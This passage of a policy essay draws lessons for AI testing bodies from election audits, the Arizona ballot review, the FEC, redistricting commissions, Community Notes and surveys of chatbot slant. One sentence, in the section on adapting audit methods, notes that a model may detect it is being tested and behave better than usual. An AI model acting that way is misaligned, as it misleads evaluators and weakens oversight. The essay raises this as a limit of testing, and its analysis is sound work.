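| Read about Bolsonaro allies who accepted the result | Bolsonaro's warmest supporters | Confident in the election | 20.0% | 28.5% |

Losing in 2020 lowered confidence by 28 points, roughly two and a half to five times as much as the messages raised it. The doubts also lasted much longer. In late 2022, 55% of Republicans still said that Biden had won only through fraud or that they weren't sure he had won fairly. Stricter rules don't seem to be an easy remedy either. MIT Election Data and Science Lab's *Voter Confidence* finds no clear evidence that prominent measures such as voter identification laws change people's confidence.

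The pattern reversed when Trump won in 2024. The Pew Research Center found that 93% of his voters thought that election was run well, up from 21% in 2020. Among the Democratic candidate's voters, the figure fell only from 94% to 84%, so losing doesn't always destroy confidence. Kamala Harris conceded the day after the election, whereas Trump had spent months calling his 2020 defeat a fraud. States United, in *Tracking Attitudes About Voters' Confidence in Elections*, likewise attributes part of the change in confidence after the 2024 election to officials who stopped claiming fraud. The 2020 figures probably reflect both disappointment at losing and Trump's claims, and nobody can separate the two effects precisely.

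The winner effect also appears in AI oversight, where Americans trust the government more to regulate AI when their own party is in power. The election evidence suggests that explaining the tests well could narrow this partisan gap somewhat, but that what party leaders say about the testers will matter more.

### The Arizona ballot review

In 2021, people who doubted Biden's win in Arizona ran their own audit. He had won the state by about 10,500 votes, and most of its voters live in Maricopa County. Workers from both parties had already checked a sample of ballots there by hand and found no discrepancies. The Republican majority in the state Senate still demanded all 2.1 million of the county's ballots and hired Cyber Ninjas, a small Florida company with no experience auditing elections. Its chief executive had shared claims that the election was stolen. The Senate paid $150,000, and groups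 led by Trump's allies gave more than $5 million.

Workers recounted the ballots in a Phoenix arena. Some photographed the paper to look for bamboo fibres, because of a rumour that someone had flown in fake ballots from Asia. The county's Republican-majority board called the review a sham.

Cyber Ninjas reported in September 2021 that Biden had won the county by 360 votes more than the official count showed. That finding should have been unusually persuasive, because it came from people who had reason to report the opposite. But the same report also raised suspicions about tens of thousands of ballots, for example because voters appeared to have moved house. The county later rejected nearly all of these allegations. Trump ignored the recount and said the review had found fraud.

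The review doesn't seem to have changed many minds. Two months later, the Center for Election Innovation & Research's *Nov 2021 Election Integrity Survey* (2021) found that Republicans and Trump voters still strongly supported "full forensic audits", and that many still expected such reviews to overturn results. About 46% thought officials would deliberately miscount votes in 2022. The survey was national, and no experiment isolated the review's effect, so it may have persuaded some people in Arizona.

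The Arizona review may also have made auditing more partisan. Jaffe and colleagues found that Republicans and independents strongly preferred outside contractors to election officials as auditors, while Democrats trusted contractors less. The researchers trace this split to that review and a similar one in Wisconsin.

The review's sponsors never had to say beforehand what finding would settle the matter, so when the recount went against them, they could turn to the other allegations. An adversarial collaboration would have made them specify that finding first.

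### What AI testers could borrow

A testing body could copy much of the ritual of a risk-limiting audit. It might work like this:

1. The body writes a large secret bank of test questions. It publishes the pass mark and a digital fingerprint of the bank, as a guard against later changes.
2. The developer submits the final version of its model and can't alter it during the test.
3. An official rolls dice in public to choose the questions.
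4. Experts named by the developer and by its critics watch the test and the scoring, as candidates' representatives watch a recount.
5. The body publishes the score straight away, and the questions once it has replaced them.

Setting the pass mark first would stop officials from adjusting it to suit a company they liked or disliked. Choosing the questions with dice would address the suspicion that someone had picked easy or impossible ones, and rival observers could confirm that the testing body followed its own rules. None of this requires the public to understand the model. But the observers would have to keep dangerous questions secret, whereas anyone can look at a ballot. *Election Transparency* (Case, Atkeson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Florida project that puts ballot images online next to the audit results.

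Some of the mathematics also carries over. If a model fails on a share p of the questions in the bank, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)^n. So if it passes 299 questions without a failure, the testing body can rule out, at the 5% level, a failure rate of 1% or more across the bank. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the body would need almost 30,000 questions without a failure. When even one failure would be serious, small samples are far less useful than they are in elections.

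This calculation also covers only the questions in the bank. Attackers don't choose their requests at random, and they will think of some that the testers did not. Inspecting a ballot doesn't change it, but a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

AI testers also have no equivalent of the full hand count. Election officials who get a worrying sample can keep going until they have seen every ballot, which should settle the argument about the count. AI testers can always run another test, so someone has to decide how much testing is enough, and people who dislike the result can always say it was too little. The testing body could at least publish that decision before testing begins.

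## Does sharing control between political camps make a body more credible?

Rival observers can reassure people who fear that the other side controls a test. Lawmakers could go further and build that reassurance into the oversight body itself. They could appoint neutral experts to keep politics out, give each party the same number of seats, or require every decision to have support from opposing groups. Real bodies often mix these designs, but each has a weakness. Experts can lose their reputation for neutrality, balanced boards can deadlock, and a body that needs agreement may reach no decision on the questions that divide people most.

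### What an endorsement cost *Nature*

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president and criticised Donald Trump's handling of the covid pandemic. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how Americans reacted to learning this. In the summer of 2021, half of 4,260 adults read a summary of the endorsement and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

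Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in the journal's knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and in its impartiality by 0.63. It led Biden supporters to think the journal slightly more knowledgeable (by 0.11) but no more impartial. The gap in trust between the two camps roughly doubled on impartiality and more than tripled on knowledge.

The endorsement also made Trump supporters less likely to choose an article from *Nature*. When the survey offered articles about vaccines and new covid variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for the one from *Nature*, but only about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement did. Their trust in American scientists in general also fell a little. The journal lost readers' trust without noticeably changing anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

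Trust fell most among Trump supporters who hadn't expected *Nature* to take sides. This suggests they learned something new about the journal, rather than just being reminded of politics. If so, a body that people think is neutral has the most trust to lose by taking sides. But the experiment took place in a single session, so the effect may have faded, and *Nature* is far better known than any AI testing body.

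AI overseers can't avoid taking public positions, because a statement that a model is unsafe is a position. Zhang points to an earlier experiment in which climate scientists lost little or no credibility by arguing for particular policies. A testing body could therefore probably recommend a safeguard or advise against a release with much less risk than endorsing a candidate. The risk of supporting a bill that only one party wants is somewhere in between, but Zhang did not test anything like that. Neutral staff also can't stop politicians from using their work, as Howard Lutnick did when he presented the American centre's report on DeepSeek as proof of American dominance.

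### Seats for each party

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces American campaign finance law, limits each party to three of its six seats to balance party control. At least four members must agree before it makes policy or enforces the law (Garrett, 2023, *Federal Election Commission*). Neither party's members can use the commission on their own to punish opponents, but three members can also block a case against their own side.

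Ann Ravel, a Democrat who served on the commission until 2017, counted ties in about 3% of substantive enforcement votes in 2006 and 30% in 2016. IVN's *No Referee in the Midterms* reports that party-line ties were increasing before the commission stopped work in 2025. Democrats accuse Republicans of refusing to enforce the law, and Republicans accuse Democrats of using it as a weapon. Some complaints deserve to be dropped, so a tie isn't always a failure. But Adav Noti, a former associate general counsel at the commission who now runs a group that campaigns for stricter enforcement, says in WBHM's *The Federal Election Commission is down to 2 members* that the commission "was not accomplishing very much of any value" even with every seat filled.

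The four-vote rule also makes it easy to shut the commission down. Trump fired its Democratic chair in early 2025, and other departures left it with too few members to act from May 1. A year later it still couldn't investigate, issue fines or write rules (NOTUS, *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question*, 2026). *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (NOTUS, 2026) puts the backlog at 195 enforcement matters. In February 2026 Trump nominated two Republicans but no Democrat, which Democratic senators called a break with precedent (Office of Senator Alex Padilla, *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners*). The commission kept publishing candidates' financial reports, which doesn't require a vote. That supports letting an AI testing body's staff publish without a vote.

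In an AI licensing authority with six members, the effect of a tie would depend on the default. Three members could keep a model off the market if licences needed four votes, or get it released if blocking it needed four. The party that preferred the default would have little reason to compromise.

Experience with state commissions that draw election districts suggests that shared control need not end in deadlock. Virginia divided its commission equally between Republicans and Democrats, and half the members were serving legislators. It failed to agree in 2021, and the state's supreme court had to draw the maps. California's commission has five Democrats, five Republicans and four people from neither party, excludes recent politicians, and needs at least three votes from each of these groups to adopt a map. It agreed on maps in both 2011 and 2021. Two states are too few to show which feature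 made the difference. Agreement also did not make the maps permanent, because in 2025 California's voters temporarily replaced the commission's congressional map with one that favoured Democrats, in response to a Republican map in Texas.

It is less clear whether party balance makes people trust a body more. No published experiment seems to have varied only the party mix of an expert panel. The closest may be a 2022 study in seven countries by Alexandra Flores and colleagues. They asked people about covid policies and randomly varied who had proposed them. Left and right disagreed less about a policy when a coalition of both sides or nonpartisan experts proposed it than when one side's politicians did. But the study described the proposers only briefly, with no record of tied votes or empty seats. In the Californian experiment on citizens' panels, mentioning advocates for each side lowered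 trust slightly, if at all.

### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the largest working system that requires agreement across camps. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate them as helpful or unhelpful. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have adopted or tested similar systems, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026).

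Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who worked for the company when it was called Twitter, published the original method. The software never asks volunteers about their politics. It works out their viewpoints from their past ratings, using this equation:

predicted rating = average + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A rating is 1 if the volunteer finds the note helpful and 0 if not. Volunteers who like most notes get a higher leniency score. Each volunteer and each note also has a viewpoint, which is a positive or negative number. When the two viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. Note quality is the approval that shared viewpoints can't explain. The software estimates leniency, viewpoints and quality together from the ratings, and a note appears only if its quality score is at least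 0.40.

Suppose the average is 0.4 and every rater has a leniency of 0. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1, and right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. A hundred people rate each of two notes.

| | Note liked by one side | Note liked by both |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 41 of 50 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 41 of 50 |
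| Share of all raters | 90% | 82% |
| Note viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note quality | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Predicted rating, left-leaning rater | 0.4 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.4 + 0 + 0.42 + 0 = 0.82 |
| Predicted rating, right-leaning rater | 0.4 + 0 + 0.10 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.4 + 0 + 0.42 + 0 = 0.82 |
| Does it appear? | No | Yes |

Twitter's earlier rule showed any note that at least 84% of raters found helpful. That rule would have shown the one-sided note and hidden the other.

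If only left-leaning people rate a note, their approval could mean that it is good or merely that it suits them. The software assumes mostly the latter. Among the numbers that fit the ratings, it prefers those with the smallest penalty, which for each note is

penalty = 0.15 × quality² + 0.03 × viewpoint²

If 100 left-leaning raters all like a note, quality and viewpoint must together add 0.6 to the average of 0.4. The penalty on quality is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint, so the total penalty is smallest when quality adds 0.1 and viewpoint adds 0.5. The note stays hidden until people on the other side approve of it too.

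### Do both sides trust the notes?

Notes that pass this test appeal to more Republicans than notes chosen by a simple vote. In a December 2021 survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues found that these notes scored higher for helpfulness than the alternatives, by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and about three among Democrats. In a larger survey the following April, people who saw a selected note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. That effect did not differ significantly by party, although nearly 80% of Democrats and only about half of Republicans called the notes helpful.

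Twitter's own staff ran these studies. They explained where the notes came from only at the end of the survey, so participants were probably reacting to the notes themselves rather than to how the software had chosen them.

An independent experiment also suggests that the content matters most. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans misleading and accurate posts. Depending on the participant, the misleading posts carried a bare warning from expert fact-checkers, a bare warning from community fact-checkers or a full community note. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for the expert warning, 0.57 for the community warning and 0.63 for the note.

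People evidently valued the explanation, since attributing an unexplained warning to the community did not help. Trump supporters trusted the notes less than Biden supporters did (0.58 against 0.68), and explanations helped them least when the misleading post suited their own politics. Drolsbach and colleagues did not test explanations written by experts, which might have worked just as well.

Requiring agreement may also change how participants behave. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared volunteers before and after Twitter dropped the 84% rule in February 2022. Afterwards they divided less neatly into two opposing groups, even though the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Other changes on the platform could have contributed, but if the change of rule was responsible, people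 on a mixed panel might vote less predictably along party lines when they need support from the other side, even if they don't become friendlier.

### Late notes and missing notes

Most notes never appear. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed X's public data from June 2026 and found that X had published 10.85% of the notes they studied. The rate was 27% for notes on scams and 22% for AI and technology, but 9% for covid, 7% for elections and 6% for Israel and Gaza. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024.

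Notes also tend to arrive late. Arora and colleagues cite a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that volunteers took a median of 10.4 hours to write the first note and another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. It also found that 87.9% of notes never got enough votes for a verdict. AI programs can now write notes too, but people still have to rate them, so the shortage of raters remains.

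Agreement between people with opposing views can collapse after a Community Note appears on X. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, more often on posts about health or politics. Once a note was visible, people who shared its author's viewpoint tended to add support, while opponents voted it down. The data end in mid-2024, but members of any body that publishes a joint finding could face similar pressure to withdraw their support.

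An AI testing body would have far fewer questions to settle than X and could pay its reviewers, so it should be able to avoid the worst delays. Paying reviewers would help less on topics where the camps disagree.

### Asking both parties whether a chatbot is slanted

The Trump administration wants AI to be "free from ideological bias" but hasn't said how to define or measure bias, as Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* points out. An official who decided what counted as neutral would probably convince only one side. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked people in both parties to judge.

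Researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers without knowing which model had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 of these judgments. According to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, people in both parties thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant at all eight companies, and Democrats saw one at seven. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least. xAI's models came second for left-leaning slant, although its owner, Elon Musk, promises unbiased answers.

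The Democrats' answers are especially informative because the Democrats were going against their own side, as the Republican officials did when they defended the 2020 election. Independents also saw a slant on many topics. This kind of agreement gives a regulator a measure that would be hard to dismiss as partisan. The rankings are out of date, though, because companies have replaced most of those models.

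A simple instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less biased, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. But people may see a wrong answer as neutral or an accurate one as slanted. Hall told Harrison that on some matters of fact or principle, accuracy may have to outweigh perceptions of slant. Constant neutrality can also favour the status quo.

Repeating such a large survey often would be expensive, so Hall hopes that AI models will one day predict how people would rate an answer. Models don't seem ready for that. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that they often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

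### Principles that two groups accepted

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public help write the principles for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) explains how they did it:

1. They recruited about 1,000 American adults who had some familiarity with AI.
2. Participants voted on proposed rules and added their own, contributing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.
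3. Staff removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, repetitive or technically impossible, which left 275.
4. Software found two groups of participants who tended to vote alike. Only statements with enough support in both groups survived.
5. Staff merged similar statements and reworded them as principles for training.
6. Anthropic trained one small model on these principles and another on its own.

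The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The two models were equally capable, and people found them equally helpful. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

The two groups could not agree on whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty or the other way round, so neither principle was adopted. But a chatbot still has to give some answer when users ask about taxes or vaccine mandates. When the written principles don't cover a question, the training data and the company's other choices shape the answer. That may help explain why both models' answers still resembled liberals' opinions slightly more than conservatives'.

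*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing consensus that developers should not be the only people who decide how models behave. In the paper's exercise, staff still decided who could take part, what to remove and how to word the results, though Anthropic published many of these decisions. People who distrust the company might accept the vote and still object to the editing. The two groups in the exercise were defined by how participants voted in it, so they were not the same as Republicans and Democrats.

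### True findings that one side rejects

Some accurate information will never win support from both camps. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation failed to get enough agreement to appear. The centre, a campaign group that X has sued, decided which notes were accurate. But a study of 13 countries, described by Andreou and Sirivianos, also found that Community Notes did too little about polarising posts around elections.

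The problem would be serious for an AI testing body. Suppose its scientists found that criminals could easily misuse a model made by a company close to the president. If publication required agreement from both parties' appointees, the president's side could block the finding, and the other side could block a report that cleared the company. People who knew the rule would then have reason to distrust the body when it published nothing, as well as when it published a report.

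Supporters of the rule can reply that a true warning does little good if half the country dismisses it, and that the testers could lose credibility they need for the next one. That is a reasonable argument for looking hard for wording and evidence that both sides accept, but a weak reason to keep the finding secret, because companies, users and foreign governments can act on a warning that one American party rejects.

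A testing body could publish every finding and say which ones reviewers from both camps had endorsed. Readers would see where the camps agreed and still have the rest of the evidence. But they could also come to doubt sound findings that lacked the endorsement. Andreou and Sirivianos mention a similar effect in research on false headlines, where warnings on some made the others seem more accurate. The camps could avoid part of this problem by agreeing on the test before anyone knew the result, as in an adversarial collaboration.

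### People who belong to neither camp

Balancing two parties doesn't make a body more credible to someone who rejects both. Researchers often leave such people out of their studies. Zhang dropped the 8.8% of participants who supported neither Biden nor Trump, so the study doesn't show how they reacted to *Nature*'s endorsement.

Community Notes places every rater on a single line, which mostly runs from political left to right. When Andreou and Sirivianos added a second line, it improved predictions of how people would rate notes. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about covid and Ukraine lay furthest out on it, but nobody asked the raters whom they trusted. If they are right, two people can agree on taxes and immigration and still disagree about whether to believe an official laboratory.

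X rarely publishes notes that divide people in this way. Among heavily rated notes on which left and right largely agreed, it published 71.5% of those that split people least along the second line and 11.7% of those that split them most. Some notes may have gone unpublished because they were less helpful.

The system also gives dissenters a reason to conform. The original software ignored raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. This kept out careless and malicious raters, but it could also exclude thoughtful people who disagreed with everyone else.

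An AI overseer could reserve seats for people outside both parties, as California does on the commission that draws its district maps. But many Americans who belong to neither party still lean towards one, and others have no strong objection to either, so party registration is a poor way to find people who distrust institutions. Survey questions about trust would work better, though people who wanted a seat could learn which answers would qualify them.

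Once distrustful people had seats, lawmakers would have to decide how much power to give them. If every decision needed their approval, they could stop the body from acting, and some of them might want to. They could fairly complain that the two parties still ran the body if their own votes were only advisory.
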